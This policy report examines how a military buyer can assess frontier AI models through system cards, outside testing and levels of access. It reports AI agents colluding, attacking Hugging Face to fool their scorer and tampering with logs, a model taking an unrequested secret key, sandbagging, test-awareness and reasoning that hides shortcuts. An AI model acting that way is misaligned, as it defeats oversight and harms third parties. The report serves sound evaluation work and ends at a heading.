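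Relying on sellers to disclose how their AI systems perform has failed in one part of public purchasing. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that companies filled in about AI systems they sell to American local governments. The form has 23 questions, including how well the system performs. In 21 of the 39, the company gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure. In another, the company claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. In interviews, sellers often described the form as a chance to advertise. Some buyers didn't want technical detail, and one city official only wanted to know how the product solves the problem.

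The Pentagon has more expertise than a city and can ask for answers in confidence, which gives developers one less reason to be vague, but it still faces some of the same obstacles. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of AI systems that public bodies buy from outside companies, describes buyers who lack the capacity to evaluate a system or negotiate with large technology firms, and sellers who cite trade secrets to protect their data and methods. Publishing more would not fully solve this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many of the key details should stay confidential and that it takes an expert to interpret them.

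More information doesn't always lead to better choices, either. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people worked through ten rounds of each task and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. When participants saw an accuracy score for each system, but not a second score for the quality of its data, they avoided enough of the poor systems to offset a doubling in their number. Participants in another condition saw both scores, but handed over only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. The accuracy scores helped because they were true and every system had one, but a buyer has no assurance of either when a developer chooses its own tests.

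The buyer can also use its own data to test the model before paying. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) analyses this as a game between buyer and seller. One danger is that details of the order leak and help the seller decide which buyers to deceive. Similarly, a developer that learned the Pentagon's test questions could train a model to pass the test.

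### When sellers act honestly

Most people do get their cars mended, so something must keep many experts honest. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains what could do so. In its model, a customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which, but the expert finds out. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, while an expensive one cures both. The expert can cheat by giving too little treatment, giving too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after supplying the cheap one.

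They prove that the market prevents all three kinds of cheating, at no cost, under these conditions:

- Customers are alike in how likely they are to have the major problem and in what a cure is worth to them.
- A customer who gets a diagnosis stays with the same expert for the treatment.
- Either liability or verifiability applies. Liability means that the expert cannot supply the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one. Verifiability means that the expert cannot charge for a treatment other than the one supplied.

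Verifiability works through prices. If the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one costs 6, an expert who charges 6 and 10 earns 4 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who understand this go to experts who earn the same margin on both treatments, which gives experts a reason to set prices that way. Under liability, customers expect to pay the higher price whatever happens, so the expert in effect charges one price for everything and earns most by using the cheapest treatment that works, which is the one the customer needs. With neither safeguard, the expert always supplies the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Customers foresee this and stay away unless the price is low enough to justify the risk.

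When a developer sells the Department a frontier model, too little treatment would mean weaker safeguards or less testing than the job requires. Verifiability would let the Department confirm what safety work the developer had done. Under liability, the developer could not supply a model unfit for the job.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that both are hard to secure even for cars. A repaired part may fail later for reasons unrelated to the repair, and a driver with a full guarantee has less reason to take care. Asking the mechanic for the old part helps only a driver who can tell an oil filter from an air filter. The military case is harder because the Department runs models inside other companies' software, feeds them its own data, and may give them work the developer never planned for. A developer could therefore often argue, sometimes correctly, that the user caused a failure. The Pentagon's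 needs are also less uniform than its appearance as a single buyer suggests, because a clerk and a targeting cell need very different amounts of safety from the same model.

### The 2011 experiment

In theory, liability and verifiability work equally well. Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 undergraduates, who traded in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a 50 per cent chance of needing a high-quality product. A product was worth 10 points to the buyer if it met the need and nothing otherwise. High quality cost the seller 6 points and low quality cost 2. Sellers posted their prices, and buyers decided whether to buy without knowing which quality they needed. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points. Participants' points were converted to cash, about 14 euros per person on average.

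The researchers switched four features on and off, which gave 16 versions of the market. The features were liability, verifiability, reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before) and competition (buyers could choose among the four sellers). The table shows efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| Rules for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
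|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability or verifiability | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability only | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability only | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. In the basic market, which had no liability, buyers who needed high quality got low quality more than half the time, and buyers earned less on average than the 1.6 points they would have had for staying out. Verifiability alone did not help in that market. Only about 4 per cent of sellers' price pairs gave the equal margins that the theory predicts, and nearly all the rest made low quality more profitable to supply. Pricing explains only part of the failure, because even at equal margins sellers gave high quality to about 40 per cent of the buyers who needed only low quality. Dulleck and colleagues think the deeper reason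 is that many sellers cared how their own earnings compared with the buyer's. Verifiability worked somewhat better when combined with competition and reputation, but more than half the possible gains were still lost.

Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers but did not make sellers more honest. With neither liability nor verifiability, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45 to 63 per cent, but those who needed high quality were no more likely to get it. The researchers suggest that reputation may have made buyers too trusting. Even in the basic market with no safeguards, however, 27 per cent of sellers supplied the right quality in every round.

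*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports a similar experiment with language models in place of people. With verifiability alone, none of the AI buyers approached a seller. This is weak evidence about how companies behave, but it is consistent with the students' results.

### From the laboratory to the Pentagon

The number of sellers is the easiest part of the experiment to apply to the Pentagon. Each group of students had four sellers, and the CDAO made its 2025 awards to four developers. In theory, a small number of sellers affects prices more than honesty. *The information paradox in a monopolist's credence goods market* summarises earlier theory as showing that even a single seller won't cheat if it is liable for insufficient treatment. The Pentagon wants several models so as not to depend on one, but in the experiment, more choice without liability got buyers lower prices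 but not better quality.

The students who acted as buyers are a much worse match for the Pentagon. They could only accept or refuse a posted price, and they remembered only their own deals. The Pentagon can negotiate terms, test before it buys, pool the experience of 2 million users and refuse to deal with a company again. These advantages could make reputation matter more than it did in the laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their weak results for reputation with the large effects that other researchers found in experiments on experience goods, where buyers always discovered cheating. Whether a developer has to worry about its reputation with the Pentagon therefore depends on whether the Pentagon notices when a model fails. The Pentagon may be less able to notice than the students, who learned after every round whether the product had met their need.

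The Pentagon's bargaining power also has limits. It is the dominant American military buyer, but its 2025 awards were small compared with OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic was willing to lose the Pentagon's business in 2026 rather than accept its terms. Developers also have many civilian customers, and a public scandal could cost them more than any defence contract is worth. They therefore have much more reason to avoid failures the public would hear about than classified ones.

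The liability result needs the most caution. The rules of the experiment made it impossible for sellers to supply too little quality, so nobody had to prove anything in court. The 84 per cent therefore shows what perfect, free enforcement achieves, and any real contract would achieve less. The student sellers also knew exactly what each buyer needed, whereas a developer doesn't know how its model will behave in a war. Dulleck and colleagues observe that experts who are liable and unsure tend to overtreat, as doctors do when they fear a lawsuit. The equivalent for a developer might be a model that refuses more requests, which the Pentagon does not want.

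The weak result for verifiability may partly reflect how the students felt about unequal earnings, which may matter less to companies. But verifiability has a limit whoever the seller is. If the Department confirmed that a developer had run every test it reported and that every score was accurate, it would know what safety work it had bought, but not whether that work was enough for a model used to choose targets. If more work was needed, the developer would have no more reason than before to do it.

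## System cards as evidence for high-stakes use

A system card is the main public record of a developer's safety work. The longest 2026 cards contain hundreds of test results, mostly about a model's general behaviour, the area where the Department relies most on developers. An officer deciding whether a model may nominate targets still needs to work out which results apply to that job and how much they prove.

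### What the cards contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with a summary of what OpenAI thinks matters most about the launch. Longer chapters cover how the model handles harmful requests, how often it makes factual errors, whether it respects restrictions, and how well it resists manipulation. The manipulation tests cover jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page. The card describes the training data in a few lines and names no dataset, so the description doesn't help a reader check for planted triggers.

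Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separately covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google also describes its elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, without which a dangerous model can look harmless in a test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing some biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the November successor, refers readers to another card. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models together.

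xAI had published much less when it won its Pentagon award. In July 2025 a technology policy researcher at the Cato Institute told the magazine Reason that the company had released "startlingly little documentation" on its model's values, according to Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies*. The card for Grok 4, which came out that August, was a few pages long. It covered refusals, honesty and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

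### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and made some of this compulsory. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information satisfies the law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

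SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and it must occur in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful federal government activity. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets or national security. It therefore doesn't require anyone to publish how often a model invents details in intelligence summaries, even if a strike based on an invented detail could kill more than 50 people.

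### From a card to an assurance case

Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and railways often have to present an assurance case, which consists of a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For instance, a railway might claim that a train's brakes will stop it within 800 metres on wet track with a full load. The evidence is a set of measured stops, and the argument is that the test track, the load and the number of stops represent normal service. If a mechanic later fits different brake pads, the measurements are still accurate but the argument no longer holds. The British Ministry of Defence, in its safety standard, asks contractors for such a case for a given use in a given environment.

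A system card mostly supplies evidence, and the argument in it supports the developer's own decision to release the model to the public. The Department has a different decision to make, so it has to write its own claim and its own argument. Five questions help to establish whether a card's evidence can carry them:

1. Did the tests cover the version the Department will use, in a similar setting?
2. Could someone else repeat them?
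3. Does the card include bad results?
4. Who did the work?
5. Is the card current?

### The Astra card and an intelligence unit

Suppose an intelligence unit is considering using GPT-6 Astra to summarise reports and nominate targets. The unit might claim that the model invents or distorts an important detail in fewer than one summary in 1,000, even when an enemy has planted some of the reports.

To measure factual errors, OpenAI tested Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, and it warns that the error rates don't describe ordinary use. The unit learns that Astra has improved, but not how often it makes errors when summarizing documents like the unit's own.

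The prompt injection results are more relevant to the worry about planted reports. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, up from 96.23 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would get through about 3 per cent of the time. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test them, used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated a success rate of 8.5 per cent over 15 attempts, compared with 27 per cent for Sol. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks differed, but Gray Swan's figure better describes the risk from an enemy who can plant 15 reports. Both tests hide instructions in what the model reads, so neither measures whether a false intelligence report without instructions would mislead it.

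A small change in the wording of a task can greatly change how a model behaves, and nobody knows in advance which wording an analyst will use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious actions, such as contributing harmful code to other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent).

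Outsiders could repeat only some of the tests. HealthBench, a set of medical questions, is public, but OpenAI drew many other test cases from private conversations. OpenAI also notes that its graders, data and policies change, so readers generally can't compare this card's scores with those in older cards.

The card does a good job of disclosing bad results. OpenAI reports, for instance, that Astra looked for a way around a warning or access restriction in 19 per cent of the runs in one test, down from 64 per cent for Sol. The company also warns that Astra's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to misbehaviour.

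OpenAI did most of the testing itself and used its own models to grade much of it. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking checked Astra's reasoning for signs that it was trying to satisfy the graders. AISI, Gray Swan and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, were outside testers, but Apollo had only three days with a near-final version.

OpenAI revised the card on three dates in its first month, so a unit that read it only on launch day would have missed later changes. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its warning that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September, it corrected the card's HealthBench scores, which had come from misconfigured tests.

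The card would support a claim that Astra is harder to manipulate than Sol and makes fewer errors of certain kinds, which is useful to a unit choosing between the two. The card doesn't support the claim about one summary in 1,000, because OpenAI didn't set out to measure that and nobody could calculate it from what OpenAI did measure.

### How much a clean result proves

Several of the card's best results are tests in which the unwanted behavior never occurred. Astra never tried to bypass a second model that had blocked one of its actions, and it never attacked a decoy that OpenAI had planted in a set of very hard hacking tasks. These results are encouraging, but how encouraging depends on the number of trials.

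Suppose the unit runs 300 representative trials and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is therefore about 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. For larger numbers of trials with no failures, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials.

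| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still open at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The unit would need about 3,000 summaries with no errors to support its claim that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. It would need about 300,000 with no invented targets to rule out a rate of one in 100,000, and someone would have to check every summary against the original reports.

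These figures assume that the trials resemble the real work and that the checkers catch every failure. If the checkers catch only half the failures, 300 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent. If the 300 trials are 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and the model tends to pass or fail a scenario as a whole, the unit has closer to ten independent trials. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

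Readers often can't do this calculation because they don't know how many trials lie behind a percentage. OpenAI lists Astra's rate of destructive actions in simulated workplaces as 0.0 per cent, but the table gives no trial counts. Readers can sometimes infer a minimum. In the row for circumventing restrictions, Sol scored 0.2 per cent in one condition, and a single failure rounds to 0.2 only if there were at least 400 trials. If Astra had the same number of trials, its score of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75 per cent.

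OpenAI's results are much more useful where it gives the counts, because readers can calculate a rate from a known sample. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, let each model take the final turn, and had a monitor flag behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 serious flags, or about 630 per million tasks, and Sol received 73. Applying a rate measured on OpenAI's software engineering tasks to the work of intelligence analysts would still need justification.

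### Models that recognise tests

These calculations fail if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before answering, in a chain of thought that evaluators can search for remarks about tests. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the maximum. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, made them in 27.7 per cent of runs at the high setting. Because of these remarks and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

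If a model recognised half of the unit's 300 tests as tests and behaved well in those regardless of how it usually behaves, only the other 150 would provide evidence about real use. A clean result would then leave open a failure rate of up to about 2 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. If the model recognised all 300, the result would provide no evidence about real use.

A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. In the AISI simulations, Astra often considered whether the environment was fake and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in it. It may have attacked the outside targets because it thought they were part of the simulation. AISI says it can't yet tell whether this was the reason, and adds that in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before doing something forbidden.

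OpenAI tried to measure how much recognising a test affected the models' results when it replayed coding tasks. After it excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers asked Astra to underperform, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

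Realistic tests seem to make a model less likely to mention that it is being tested. Astra mentioned being in a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, far less often than in Apollo's invented scenarios, although the two groups measured this in different ways. Old intelligence reports with known outcomes would make a better test for the unit than invented ones.

### Late cards and government versions

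In 2025 developers published some system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and its card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and CDAO announced xAI's award five days later. The Grok 4 card is dated 20 August, so CDAO did not rely on a published card for xAI's newest model when it made the award.

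SB 53 has since made it riskier for large developers to publish system cards late. A card that appears on release day still leaves a military reader little time, since Hegseth's goal is to deploy new models within 30 days. Cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued cards for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so an official who approved the June model would have been two versions behind by November.

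The problem is harder when the government gets a different version of the model. Reason cites a report in The Verge that the Claude models made for government had "looser guardrails", and notes that Anthropic had not published the changes. OpenAI's draft contract wording on "minimal refusal rates", which both parties deny agreeing to, also suggested a model that would refuse less. Once a developer changes what a model refuses, the parts of the system card about harmful requests no longer describe the product. Further training can also change other behaviour unintentionally, so someone has to rerun the other tests before relying on them.

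The safeguards around a model may differ even if the weights are identical. When OpenAI released Astra to the public, it added a second layer of protection, a monitor that checks the model's tool use for signs of misbehaviour. A classified network would need its own copy of that monitor and cleared staff to act on the alerts. Without them, the Department would have less protection than a member of the public. A customer could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking the developer to list every difference between the version described in the system card and the version it delivers.

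### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three episodes from 2026 show how published safety evidence can fall short even when a developer prepares it carefully. The first concerns Anthropic's August risk report, which covered, among other things, how much the company's models were speeding up its own AI research. The speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors could develop new models faster than anyone can check them.

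Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also gave a fuller private version to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding a factor of two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

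METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", because the uncertainty was much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's own best estimate for October 2026 was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

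Anthropic's sentence left readers more confident than the company was, though Anthropic could fairly reply that the sentence matched its central estimate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had also objected that the argument in the company's previous report, from February, overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated the research.

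The correction took almost three months to reach the public, and it was incomplete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which the company described as confidential information that could speed up its competitors. Readers who had relied on Anthropic's word now rely partly on METR's. This is an improvement because METR saw the evidence and was free to disagree, but most of the public still can't check the conclusion.

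### A training error at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning too. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, while the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

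An outsider could hardly have found this mistake. They would have needed the training records to see where the penalty was applied, and they would have had to compare what the model wrote with what it did to see the effect. A customer with only the finished model would have had no reason to look. Google deserves credit for publishing the mistake, which it used to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But the Department can't count on finding such an error itself, and it can't know how many similar ones other developers have missed or not disclosed.

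### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious of the three cases began in July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an AI agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages.

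The agents soon worked out how to generate the hidden strings without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also tampered with the record of their actions, and the investigators found signs of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that they examined. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

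Work published before July had warned of this in general terms. It was well known that models sometimes cheat on tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described an exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR added that this would be very hard for the models of the time, because monitors that also read the models' reasoning would catch them.

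Nobody seems to have predicted the scale of the attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the typical public example six months earlier was a single agent editing a test so that it would pass. Cotra, a specialist and one of the investigators, already knew about the attack but began the work with a "fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. A procurement official reading system cards in June therefore had little chance of anticipating it.

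Developers write system cards for models they release, so the cards also don't cover models used only internally. OpenAI says in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so customers had no card for it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but those summaries are not public.

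GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, after which OpenAI built the decoy test that Astra passed. At maximum effort and without its production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4 per cent of runs on the hardest tasks. In another new test, Sol followed improper instructions from a simulated message board 52 per cent of the time. Sol's inclination to cheat in this way was easy to measure once someone thought to do so, but OpenAI published the figures in September, two months too late to warn anyone.

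The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, and its choice excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

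### The case for cards

The Department still should not ignore system cards, partly because the critics' best material comes from developers' own documents. The public knows about Astra's declining transparency and its attacks in the AISI simulations because OpenAI published both in the card for a product it was trying to sell. The best cards are also much more informative than the fact sheets that AI companies give local governments, which often contain no performance results.

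Anthropic's August report also contained unflattering findings. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that filters dangerous requests. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi had doubted the value of these reports but, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises them because Anthropic revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. The praise is conditional on the company not leaving out the worst. Readers of a system card cannot check this, and a developer that publishes some bad results may still be withholding others.

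Publication also lets people catch mistakes. METR could criticise the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" because Anthropic had put it in writing. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had reviewed another part of the same report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the power to veto their review but made no redactions. Developers also correct themselves. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a list of corrections, including fixes to charts that had misnamed the model. A private briefing to a Pentagon official gets no such scrutiny, so an error in it may go uncorrected.

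For the intelligence unit, the most practical use of a system card is to decide what to test first. OpenAI reports that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, although it misbehaved less in most other ways. In one example, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A unit that plans to run Astra as an agent on a classified network therefore knows to test first what the model does when it finds a key that nobody told it to use.

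## What can be tested through an API and what needs the weights

With API access alone, the intelligence unit could plant a key in a simulated network, give Astra a task without telling it to use the key, and watch what it does. API access may not reveal whether someone trained the model to favour a foreign leader, because such a model could behave normally in every test the unit thinks of.

"Black-box" testing uses only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets a tester see the model's internal calculations and change its weights, while grey-box access allows only part of this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which means training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. Later experiments have so far supported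 the need for training data more clearly than the need for weights.

### Six levels of access

The levels below run roughly from least access to most. What testers can't learn at one level is often a reason to ask for the next.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | How often does the model misstate our documents? | What could it do without its safeguards? |
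| API with safeguards removed | Can it break into a well-defended network? | Did it get its results honestly? |
| Written reasoning and logs | Did it cheat, or remark that it was in a test? | What affected its answer without appearing in its reasoning? |
| Permission to fine-tune (train further) | How well can it do a task at its best? | Was it underperforming before, or did it just learn? |
| Inspection of internals | Does it internally distinguish tests from real use? | Where did that come from, and will it affect behaviour? |
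| Training data and records | Did someone add harmful examples to the data? | How well does the finished model do our job? |

These levels of access aren't strictly nested. A tester could, for instance, read the training records without ever running the model. Evaluators also need time to build tests, or deep access is of little use to them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access, and notes that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

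Outside evaluators have rarely had access beyond the third level. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* listed what evaluators had received: API-level testing, versions of models that don't refuse requests, written reasoning, a few private documents, one staff interview and some private assurances from companies. METR has since had wider access at Anthropic, but developers still largely decide who sees what.

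### What testers learn from outside

Black-box tests can reveal large differences between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, includes 25 scenarios in which AI agents do ordinary tasks and could cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, so an official who knows only that a tool uses Gemini knows little about how often it will cheat.

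System cards can't easily provide this comparison because each developer chooses its own tests. The Department could run a similar comparison of the models on GenAI.mil, using military tasks, without seeing anyone's weights. It would need its own comparison because Gray Swan's scenarios are not military and an average over 25 of them can hide a bad result in one. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so readers can't check how it scored them. The company also tested an earlier Astra model for OpenAI's system card, so it isn't completely independent of OpenAI, the developer that came first.

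Testing from outside also works at a scale that no government office could match with its own staff. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past the safeguards of 26 models. Only 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and almost three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. A few government testers who fail to break a model have therefore learned little about what a large and determined group could do.

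*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for this kind of evidence, arguing that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it shows how the actual system behaves, and that it carries less risk than deeper access. This is a good reason for a buyer to start with black-box access. But the results only apply to real use if the Department deploys the version that the testers had and that version doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

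Some questions can be tested only through an API that ordinary customers can't get. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

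The AI Security Institute ran these tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards off. It says it does this to measure a model's maximum capability, and that the versions it tests this way are not on sale. With the safeguards on, a refusal would not have shown whether the model was able to do the task. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the public product might do much worse at the same task because of its safeguards. The simulation also had no security team to fight back, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

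The result with safeguards off still matters more to the Pentagon if someone steals the weights, because the thief could remove the safeguards, or if a military customer asks for a version with fewer of them. Government testers can get that result without the weights, but only if the developer switches the safeguards off.

Black-box tests are better at proving that a model can do something than that it won't. The 12 successful runs prove that GPT-6.2 Astra can break in, but 12 runs of a safety test without a failure would still leave open a failure rate of up to 22 per cent. More runs would lower that limit, though as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a model will behave on all the others without further assumptions.

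### Reasoning, logs and further training

A tester who sees only final answers can mistake cheating for success. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore need a record of what the model did, such as the commands it ran and the files it opened, because its own account is unreliable.

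A model's written reasoning is useful alongside a log of its actions, but it can be incomplete. In Google's faulty training run, the reasoning left out more than a third of the shortcuts the model took. A log doesn't have that weakness, but it doesn't show why the model acted or reveal abilities the model never uses.

A model is "sandbagging" when it performs below its real ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) staged a contest to see whether investigators could detect this. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators.

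The investigators first spent 160 person-hours using transcripts, their own prompts and tools that read the models' internals. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, slightly worse than guessing.

Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example from the test brought both sandbagging models to full ability. Normal models sometimes improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But an official who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to see its best performance, and often doesn't need to know why it did worse before.

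Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to unlock than one that learned the same behavior another way, and only one team of investigators took part. Even so, the contest suggests that permission to fine-tune would be useful, especially since a developer can grant it through an API without sharing the weights. The Department could also use it to test how well a model's safeguards survive further training on military data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed safeguards almost entirely.

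### Looking for a planted objective

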